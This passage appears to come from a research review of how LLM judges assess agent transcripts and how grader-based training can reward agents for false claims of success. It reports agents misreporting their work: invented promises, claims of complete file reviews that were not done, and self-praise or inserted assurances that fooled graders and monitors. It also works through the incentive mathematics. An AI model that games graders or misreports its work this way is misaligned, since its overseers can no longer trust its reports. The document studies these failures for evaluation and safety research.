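| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.18 |

When the fault left the reply unchanged, the judge needed to see the steps. With the steps in view and an instruction to check them, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the correct runs. Telling a judge to check steps that it could not see achieved nothing. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the model answered the same prompt differently.)

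The instruction also mattered once the steps were visible. Paired discrimination was 0.310 higher (95% interval 0.241 to 0.382) when the prompt asked the judge to check each step than when it asked about the reply. When asked about the reply, the judge still flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 runs with an invented code and 6 of the 50 with a wrong tool.

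It is debatable whether these omissions are errors. The judge's instructions were to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, and in the runs with invented codes or wrong tools the customer received the right outcome and an accurate reply. By that standard, the judge was wrong to flag 25 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check but paid the correct refund. A developer who wants the judge to report such shortcuts has to include that in the instructions.

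When the fault changed the reply, adding the steps did not measurably change paired discrimination. Among judges told to check each step, it was +0.49 with the reply alone and +0.53 with all steps, a difference of +0.040 (interval −0.074 to +0.159), so an improvement of up to 16 points remains possible. An early stop was easy to spot from the reply alone, because the agent wrote that it was still looking into the request. Neither view made invented promises easy to catch. However, adding the steps cut false alarms from 22 in 141 correct runs to none, an improvement that this comparison does not show.

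Asking the reply-only judge to check steps rather than judge the reply lowered its false-alarm rate by 0.071. The interval for this change runs from −0.142 to zero, and after correction for multiple comparisons the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Changing both the view and the instruction raised paired discrimination across all 300 faults by 0.690. That figure depends heavily on the mix of faults, because two thirds of the faults left no trace in the reply.

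### Promises that nothing in the record supports

The invented promises come closest to testing whether a judge believes what an agent says at the end. Each promise was one of four sentences, about a replacement on its way, a cancelled subscription, a voucher or a courier, added to an otherwise correct reply. The rules in the prompt already required the reply to assert only what the tool results support. Paired discrimination was +0.18 for the judge that saw every step and had to check them, and +0.26 for the one asked to judge the reply. The difference of 0.080 has an interval from zero to 0.178, so it is unclear whether asking about the reply helped.

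Even these low figures overstate how well the judge catches false claims, because nearly all its detections came from one sentence. In the August run, the step-checking judge flagged the voucher sentence all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts. Mohammadi therefore has evidence about four sentences, not fifty independent claims. In one of the misses, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. By a keyword count, at least 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for its misses discussed the reply, and at least 11 mentioned the invented content and accepted it. A majority vote of three answers did not help, because on 32 of 42 misses none of the three answers flagged the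 run.

Recency bias explains these errors poorly, because it should have made faults at the end easier to catch. The same judge caught every wrong tool and every invented code, both of which occur at the third step, but missed most of the false statements in the last sentence. The comparison isn't a clean test of position, because the early and late faults were of different kinds. Accepting an unsupported statement does fit claim overweighting, although here the agent handled the refund correctly and the false sentence was additional.

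Runs with a wrong refund amount look more like false successes, because the reply states the authorised amount while the tool record shows a larger payment. Judges that saw the steps flagged all of these runs, but they could have noticed the wrong payment without reading the reply, so this doesn't show that they compared the reply with the record.

Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule checker found 13 failures, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that the program had inserted. In the 7 it missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved. In the inserted cases, the reply openly said that the work was unfinished. The wording of the ending may explain the lower catch rate, but the agent also stopped at an earlier point in these runs,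 and the same model served as agent and judge.

Unsupported statements also occur in runs that a benchmark passes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews 63 airline runs by Mistral Large 3 that earned full marks but that a judge flagged for breaking procedure. It confirms 60 of the flags. In one of these runs, the agent quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks on τ²-bench broke at least one procedural rule. Some of these breaches, such as writing a message and calling a tool in the same turn, matter little to a customer.

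### Keeping only the recent part of a record

Long runs often exceed what a developer wants to send to a judge, so software may drop or summarise the earlier part. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects verdicts that were correct with the full record. They replaced an early stretch of each run with a marker and kept the recent evidence, including the last tool call and its result. Across seven models, four ways of prompting and four benchmarks, 20% of the correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. The figure was 14% for judges that gave a verdict without first having to assess the evidence.

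Most correct verdicts therefore stayed correct when judges saw only the recent evidence, so the end of a run may often contain enough to judge it. Hiding the details of a group of steps, or of work passed to another agent, changed more of the correct verdicts (31% in both cases). The edits to the transcripts removed different kinds and amounts of evidence, so the comparison can't establish whether judges give late evidence more weight.

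Restoring the missing early part recovered 80% of the lost verdicts. Some of that recovery is probably due to inconsistency in the judges. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same reduced evidence recovered 23% to 33% of lost verdicts.

### What a judge adds to a checked result

An ending can also be a test result instead of a statement by the agent. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a judge's score of an agent's work adds for a developer who already knows that result and the run's cost. The agents wrote tests meant to expose known bugs in Python software. The researchers ran each test once on the faulty code to determine the final status of the agent's run: the test failed as intended, passed, could not run or was missing.

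A useful test must also pass after the real fix is applied and keep failing after an unrelated change to the software. Neither the agents nor the judges saw these further checks. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those runs produced a useful one. A good final status was therefore necessary, but most runs that had one did not produce a useful test.

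A statistical model that used only final status and cost ranked useful tests above the others with an AUROC of 0.826. Adding the score from Qwen3 32B raised this to 0.876, a gain of 0.050 (interval 0.020 to 0.081). This means that the score would put about five more of every 100 pairs of one useful and one useless test in the right order. Scores from four smaller judges added between 0.014 and 0.023, too little to distinguish from zero. When the statistical model also included eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run a test, Qwen3 32B's score added only about 0.020.

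A checked result therefore deserves much of the weight in a verdict. The final status here came from running the agent's test, so this is not a reason to trust the closing message. The judge was also more useful when the status was less conclusive. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code, its score added 0.103 to a model that used cost alone.

Giving the judge the final status raised its AUROC from 0.728 to 0.831. But its score then improved a model that already included the status by 0.056, almost the same as the 0.050 before. Most of the judge's gain therefore came from the status itself, which a developer who compares judges on accuracy alone could mistake for a better reading of the run.

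Yan and colleagues also hid every tool result from the judge. The AUROC of Qwen3 32B changed little, from 0.728 to 0.718 (interval for the change −0.070 to +0.050). On the runs that both judges could score, a 14B judge's AUROC fell by 0.047 (interval 0.005 to 0.089). The researchers warn that a score that holds up without tool results may be based on the agent's own account. It could also be based on the work itself, because the judge still had the agent's actions and the finished test. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a version that hid the agent's commentary but kept the test would be more informative.

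### Locating an error without the agent's reasoning

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) asked language models to name the step that caused the failure in each of 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run had 30 steps, with an error inserted at one of them. With the full record, GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning and kept everything else, these figures fell to 15.1%, 15.1% and 10.6%, a loss of 42 to 46 percentage points.

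The judges clearly depended on the agent's words, but they did not necessarily believe them. In many of these runs, the mistake was in the reasoning. One agent argued that a CD would do in place of a cellphone, and another declared a book "accounted for" before finding it. Deleting those sentences removes the best evidence against the agent. A simple word-based classifier, given one step at a time without the task or the other steps, found the error in all 311 runs when the reasoning was included and in 21% when it was not. A developer who removes an agent's words to protect a judge from false claims may also remove the signs of failure.

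The exact wording of the reasoning mattered little. When Xu and Gao had another model paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed by less than two points. A blunt description of the problem didn't help either. In 53 runs, the reasoning at the faulty step was a remark about the agent repeating itself, usually beginning "Repetitive loop". GPT-4.1 picked that step in only 15% of these runs, compared with 68% of the others.

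When the judges were wrong, they usually chose too late a step. GPT-4.1 placed 87 of its 128 wrong answers after the error, and Claude Sonnet 5 placed 105 of 133. This could be recency bias, but an early error also leaves more later steps to choose from, and its consequences appear later in the record. Xu and Gao came closer to testing the effect of position by adding plausible reasoning to any step after the error that lacked it. Accuracy fell by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5, and most of the answers that changed moved later, but none of the two judges' 361 correct answers moved to the last step.

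Judges trained on the benchmark's labels behaved very differently. In 310 of the 311 runs, the original reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on these runs, and both scored at least 99.7% on tasks they had not seen in training. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. The models had learned to rely on where the agent's reasoning stopped, which predicted the right answer in the training data but does not explain what went wrong.

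## Training with a grader that rewards claims of success

A judge that passes the lamp run makes one mistake. If a developer also uses that judge as a grader, training the agent with its verdicts as the reward, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever the grader scores highly, including false reports of success.

### Why a false claim can pay

The argument has four premises:

1. Among runs that leave the task unfinished, the grader passes more of those that claim success.
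2. Claiming success costs the agent less than finishing the task.
3. The agent can change its report without changing its work.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores higher.

If all four conditions hold, training will increase the share of unfinished runs that end with a claim of success. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone or know how the grader works.

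Graders differ in whether they favour such claims. Advani's judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to runs that admitted failure than to runs that claimed success, but three newer judges in Li's study accepted no more failed code fixes when they could see the agent's message than when they could not. Claiming success usually takes less work than finishing the task. On AppWorld's easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 API calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Agents can also usually write any final message after the same tool calls. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G restricted this by accepting a claim only after the model had seen measurements of its final part.

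### Eight unfinished refunds

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which compares its reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable.

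In an invented example, an agent attempts the lamp refund eight times while the payment service is down, so no attempt succeeds. It makes the same tool calls each time. The agent ends four attempts by claiming that the refund went through and the other four by disclosing that it did not. The grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Ending | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
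| Claims success | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Discloses the gap | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

Half of the attempts pass, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A pass therefore has an advantage of +1, and a fail has an advantage of −1. Three of the four attempts that claim success pass, so their average advantage is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = +0.5. Only one of the four disclosures passes, so their average is (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5. Since the attempts differ only in their endings, the agent can learn only to claim success more often from this update.

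The same grader also weakens the incentive to finish a feasible task. If finished work always passes, an agent that would claim success anyway raises its chance of passing from 0.75 to 1 by finishing. With a grader that fails all unfinished work, the chance would rise from 0 to 1. A modest penalty for time or length could therefore mean that the agent earns more reward by stopping early.

An accurate grader would fail all eight attempts, so every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Accurate grading removes the reward for false claims but doesn't, on its own, reward honest ones.

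### How large a penalty has to be

A developer could audit runs against the environment state and penalise the false claims that the audits catch. Let c be the chance that a false claim passes, d the chance that a disclosure passes, q the share of false claims that audits catch, and L the penalty subtracted from the reward of each caught claim. A false claim then earns c − qL on average and a disclosure earns d, so false claims are unprofitable when

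L > (c − d) ÷ q.

In the example, c − d is 0.5. If audits catch half of the false claims, the penalty has to exceed 1, the whole reward for a pass. It has to exceed 5 if they catch 10%, and 50 if they catch 1%. If a caught claim also loses its pass, the threshold falls by c. Large penalties make the auditor's mistakes more harmful. With a penalty of 5, an auditor that wrongly flags 5% of true claims lowers the average reward for honest, successful runs by 0.25, which could teach the agent to hedge about work it has finished.

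Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare penalties even less effective. A huge penalty for one caught claim inflates the standard deviation of its group, so the average advantage of the four claims cannot fall below about −0.38. If audits catch 10% of false claims, about two thirds of groups contain no caught claim (0.9⁴ = 0.66), and in those groups claims keep their advantage of +0.5. If the grader's verdicts are the same in every group, claims therefore have a positive average advantage however large the penalty is. Audits would have to catch about 17% of false claims for any penalty to work. Without the division, the simple formula holds. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) train without it in *Honesty Is a Race* and note that including it moves the point at which honesty persists.

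### When every run claims success

Training of this kind also makes claims of success less informative. For the invented agent from the 200 runs, a claim raised the probability of success from 70% to 82%. If training raises the share of failures that end with a claim from 50% to 75%, a claim raises the probability only to 75%. Once every run ends with a claim, the probability stays at 70% after reading it. A grader that still treats claims as it did at the start will therefore overweight them more and more as training continues.

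The training signal fades as well, because a group in which every attempt claims success offers no disclosure for comparison. For two kinds of answer, Bottman and Oblomkov derive the expected push towards the better-paid one in a group of n attempts, without dividing by the standard deviation:

push = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (difference in expected reward)

where h is the share of honest answers. With eight attempts and a difference of 0.5, the push towards claiming is 0.88 when half of the answers are honest and 0.17 when 5% are. The last honest reports therefore disappear slowly. But a developer who installs a better grader at that stage faces the same problem in reverse, because few honest reports remain to reinforce.

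### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for training on human feedback. They assume an evaluator sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run seems better under that belief. Each run has a true value G and an apparent value G_obs, which is the value the evaluator expects given what they saw. Training on this feedback maximises average G_obs instead of average G.

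They define two errors for each run:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Compared with another policy, a policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation on average and a higher apparent value. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation but a lower true value, so it gives up real performance to make a better impression.

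The theorem compares a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. If what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For every run, G_obs − G equals overestimation minus underestimation. The first policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so its average difference is larger. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, which together with its higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, or lower average underestimation, which together with its lower true value is overjustification.

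In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. A log with no message could mean that the agent hid a failed installation or never tried. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training favours an agent that hides errors. In another example, the agent produces long logs that the evaluator dislikes, because without them a successful installation would look like no installation at all.

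Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that tell the evaluator how things went, such as an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely tells the owner that the savings are growing. The algebra would still work if the agent's message counted as part of what happened, but their other examples concern hidden evidence. The theorem also describes the best possible policies, so it gives no estimate of how quickly or how often real training produces either behaviour.

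### Cases in which models learned to assure the grader

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about what it had done or said it had completed tasks when it had not. Consistent with the incentive argument, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn during reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning expresses uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It adds that models may also pick up some deception from their pretraining text, and it presents no experiment that separates these causes for o3.

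OpenAI changed what it rewarded when training the next model, gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network or hardware access, some tools returned error codes, and some requests referred to a missing image. The table shows how often each model's responses were deceptive.

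| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These improvements are large, but the two models differed in more than this training, and the tests closely resemble the situations OpenAI trained on. On a separate benchmark of unanswerable questions, the share the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. OpenAI was still testing for these behaviours in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had added tests for two more that it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

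Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, trained a chat assistant with a reward model, a language model that scores each answer according to written principles. In early experiments, the assistant learned to end many of its answers by praising them, which disrupted the scoring. The researchers added a principle against commenting on one's own response and report that it was very effective, though they do not publish how often the praise appeared before and after the change.

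They measured the reward model's weakness directly. Given principles about helpfulness, it picked the better of two answers 72.1% of the time. When they added a sentence calling the response helpful, accurate and safe, accuracy fell to 17.3%. An accuracy so far below chance implies that they attached the sentence to the worse answer. With the principle against self-comment, accuracy rose to 89.8%, higher than the 69.8% that this version scored on answers without the praise. The praise probably revealed which answer was worse, so the gain doesn't mean that the model became better at judging quality.

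Position alone cannot explain why the new principle reversed the sentence's effect, since the sentence stayed at the end. Its position might still have given it extra influence, because the reward model computes its score at the last token.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw much the same behaviour in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Another model checked each answer against a list of criteria and rewarded it only if it met all of them. Early in the project, the trained model began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed". The grader credited these statements even though it could see the whole answer and check it, so partial observation was not the problem.

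They responded by training the grader on human assessments, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73. They also added two criteria to every task, one of which requires the response to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The reward was all or nothing, so an answer that failed this criterion received no reward. The researchers write that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and illustrate it with a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model wrote just five jokes with the added criteria, whereas without them it followed its jokes with notes on the requirements they met, then revised and repeated the whole set.

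Another example shows that an answer can stop claiming success and still fail. A user wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the untuned grader wrote an invitation and then kept announcing revisions to reach five. The model trained with the tuned grader made no such claims, but its invitation contains ten exclamation marks. The full method still improved the model overall, raising its success rate on the benchmark's tasks from 51.4% to 58.1%.

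A false assurance can also appear in what looks like a tool result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes language models that simulate an agent's environment by predicting what a terminal, website or other tool would return for a given command. The simulator's training combined fixed rules with scores from a judge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator learned to insert assurances of success into its predicted tool results, or to echo the judging criteria, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. Developers can use such simulators to train agents, so an agent, or a judge of its work, might receive such an assurance as apparent evidence from the environment. Trusting tool results over the agent's statements would not help in that case.

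Some judges do not reward empty persuasion. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers. The assurances in the cases above accompanied real attempts, which may be why they worked.

### Honesty measured during training

The clearest experiments on how honesty changes during training come from Bottman and Oblomkov, who deliberately rewarded small models for an unchecked answer. In one task, the model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. Answering "correct" always earns a reward of b, even if the function has a bug. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails. Calling a buggy function "correct" is therefore a bluff with a guaranteed reward, much like a claim of success that nobody checks.

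If the model finds a working input with probability p, the honest answer earns pr on average, so honesty should survive training when pr/b is above 1. The researchers tested this on the code task, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving the honest answer on at most 20% of the relevant items.

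When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. On one set of logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% because the models became better at producing valid proofs. In a control, honest answers earned the same average reward, but at random regardless of proof quality, and honesty collapsed in all four runs. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, honesty ended at 20% to 47% when proofs were checked and at almost zero when rewards were random. A developer who measures honesty only once, early in training, could mistake a temporary fall for a permanent one.

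Increasing the reward for the honest answer helped only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of the correct functions buggy. Rewarding admissions of failure could cause a similar problem by teaching an agent to give up on tasks it could complete, so a developer who uses OpenAI's remedy also needs to measure performance on feasible tasks.

When the model's honesty fell sharply on the easier puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activations before training could still recover the right answer, so the model had kept the information but stopped giving it. The experiments used small models and a reward designed to favor bluffing, and the models answered questions about programs and puzzles rather than their own work. The results show that such a reward can produce false claims, but not that graders used in production reward bluffing.

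*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studies models closer to production, at earlier and later stages of reinforcement learning in the o3 lineage. The researchers gave copies of each model different beliefs about how it would be graded. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these were reversed. The later model's behaviour depended more on these beliefs. It broke promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, in which finishing the task required reporting falsified numbers, gave a similar result. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded, but doesn't establish that its real graders had rewarded false claims.

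### Apparent-success-seeking

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave a broader account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that are hard to check, these models often stopped early, skipped the difficult parts and presented the result as complete. Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for the general pattern, in which the model tries to look as if it performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks the pattern comes from a mixture of learned habits, probably not a deliberate plan, and suspects it is mainly caused by how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

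Greenblatt also used separate copies of the models as reviewers. They assessed fairly simple work reasonably well when told to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, they sometimes believed from the write-up that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents also excused missing work as a documented limitation or something to do later, and reviewers often accepted this. Runs in which agents cheated could look better than runs that had made more progress, so review scores were sometimes a poor guide to the work. Training on those scores would reward agents for persuasive write-ups.

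When a person asked the model whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not. Greenblatt takes this as a sign that the model may have known the work was incomplete. The case resembles that of the small models that kept the right answer in their activations after they stopped giving it. But the question also prompts the model to compare its work with the instructions, which it might not have done before.

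Greenblatt acknowledges that this evidence comes largely from personal experience with unusually hard tasks and long autonomous runs, and that it is often unclear whether a failure reflects the model's aims or its abilities. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before its context window filled up, so it may have learned to avoid being cut off. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year. In September 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that newer models still frequently made false claims of complete file reviews.

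### Could accurate grading produce the same habit?

An agent might learn to claim success even from a grader that never passes a failed run. This could happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which a model trained with a correct reward learns a goal that fits the training tasks but leads to the wrong behaviour on others. For example, if a script grades runs by checking only the environment state, it rewards only successful runs, and nearly all of these end with a true report of success. Training reinforces that report along with the work before it, so the agent may also report success on a task it cannot complete.

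Bottman and Oblomkov saw something similar. Even when honesty earned more reward on buggy functions, their models at first increasingly called those functions correct, because they were also learning to give that answer on functions that were correct. Honesty on the code task fell nearly to zero before it recovered. In the one run trained only on buggy functions, it rose from the start. Bluffs always earned reward in these experiments, so this isn't a pure case of misgeneralisation, but it does show that learning to give an answer where it is true can encourage a model to give it where it is false.

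The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If graders reward false claims, correcting their verdicts on failed runs removes the incentive. If agents are extending a habit from successful runs, developers also have to reward honest reports of failure. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks could work in either case, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. SALMON and *AdvancedIF* are better evidence for a faulty reward, because the assurances were useless to the user and either demonstrably earned credit from the graders or stopped once the grading criteria changed.

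To test why production agents falsely claim success, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, including the closing message in what one copy's grader receives and withholding it from the other's. They would count false claims on failed tasks throughout training. If these rose only in the copy whose grader received the message, that grader's verdicts would be the cause. If they rose equally in both copies, generalisation from successful runs would be more likely. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the cause of false claims in production models remains uncertain.

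### Paying for honesty separately

In the refund example, an agent that discloses a failure loses reward because one score covers both the work and the report. OpenAI has tried scoring them separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved and states whether the answer achieved it. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty. The confession doesn't change the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure.

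The method can work even if the judge is sometimes fooled. If a false denial would fool the judge half of the time, an honest confession still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half of the time. The researchers expect this to be common, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible one.

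One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to put the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence whatever its real length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the published example, the model labels its sentences with the required counts and then confesses that the first one does not seem to have 12 words.

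A false confession is hardest to catch when it says that nothing went wrong. The judge then has no particular fault to check, so verifying the confession can be as difficult as judging the original work. Barak and colleagues also found that models were less likely to confess failures caused by confusion than intentional ones, and they note that a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. The method reports bad behaviour without preventing it. If the original grader still rewards a false closing message, the agent can earn that reward and then a second one for admitting that the message was false.

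## Coding agents' final reports compared with what they did

If training rewards claims of success, agents should end up describing their work as more complete than it was. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how often coding agents do this by comparing their reports with the records of their runs. One gave agents tasks designed by the researchers, and the other used conversations between agents and working developers. Both help establish how far a judge should trust the reports, though neither tests whether judges believe them.

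### Five reviews with planted defects

In September 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent to state how it scoped its review. They didn't pressure the agent or give it any reason to lie. They planted defects in each folder to see whether the agent would find them.

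| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | Full card numbers stored and returned |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request that authorises only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect step |
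| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 | A backup that reports success while failing |

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their developers' command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. Every folder fits into the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. The proofs fill 76% of the smallest of these windows, and the other folders fill 27% or less.

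A program measures what each agent read. It finds the lines that occur in only one file of the folder and counts a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in a tool result. Listing a file's name or compiling it is not enough. The rule is lenient because a single line is enough, however long the file. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. OverclaimBench counts one of the proof reviews as complete even though GPT-5.6-sol had seen 57% of the lines when it wrote that it had read all 240 proofs.

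If an agent missed at least one file, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) decides whether the agent claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or left it undisclosed. The judge sees the agent's brief, its final message and the program's list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript, the files themselves or the tool results.

A judge of the lamp run has to work out what happened, but here a program has already established what the agent read, and the judge only has to interpret what the agent wrote about it. The researchers had the model judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed completeness or merely failed to disclose the gap. This agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, since eight verdicts from one model can share a mistake.

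### What the agents wrote about unread files

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed a complete review, in 27.5% they did not disclose the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it. The researchers call the first two groups, 80.4% of incomplete runs, misleading. The last three columns of the table show shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
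|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
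| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Which developer's models produced misleading reports less often depends on whether undisclosed gaps count as misleading. Reports from the three Claude models included an explicit claim of a complete review in 65% of incomplete runs, compared with 48% for the three GPT-5.6 models. With undisclosed gaps included, the figures are 73% and 94%.

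Some of the explicit claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 left 46 of the 221 payment files unopened and described its review as "not a sample". GPT-5.6-terra worded its report on the same folder more carefully. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. The researchers picked examples with clear wording and low coverage, so a typical case is less blatant.

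Failing to disclose a gap is less serious than making a false claim, because a reviewer can sensibly search for risky patterns without opening every file. But the prompt had asked about the scope of the review, and agents could answer accurately. In one proof review, for example, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a group of 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

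On these tasks, a judge would learn little from an agent's claim that its review was complete. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in another 409. Even if they had made the claim in all 366 complete runs, only 366 of 775 claims (47%) would be true, compared with the 32% of all runs in which agents touched every file.

### Delegating the reading

Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, which do the work separately and report back. The researchers tested whether this helps by running the Claude and GPT-5.6 models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

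| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews claiming to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it compares different sets of runs. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, while reviews that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12. An agent that knows it has not read everything can send subagents to read the rest, which turns what would have been an honest incomplete review into a complete one. This would raise the share of misleading reviews among those still incomplete without making any agent less honest.

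The main agent may also lack the information to report some of the remaining gaps. The program combines the files that the main agent and its subagents read, but the main agent may see only the subagents' summaries. If a subagent overstates its coverage, the main agent can repeat the claim without having seen which files the subagent read. It is then in much the same position as a judge reading an agent's closing message. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

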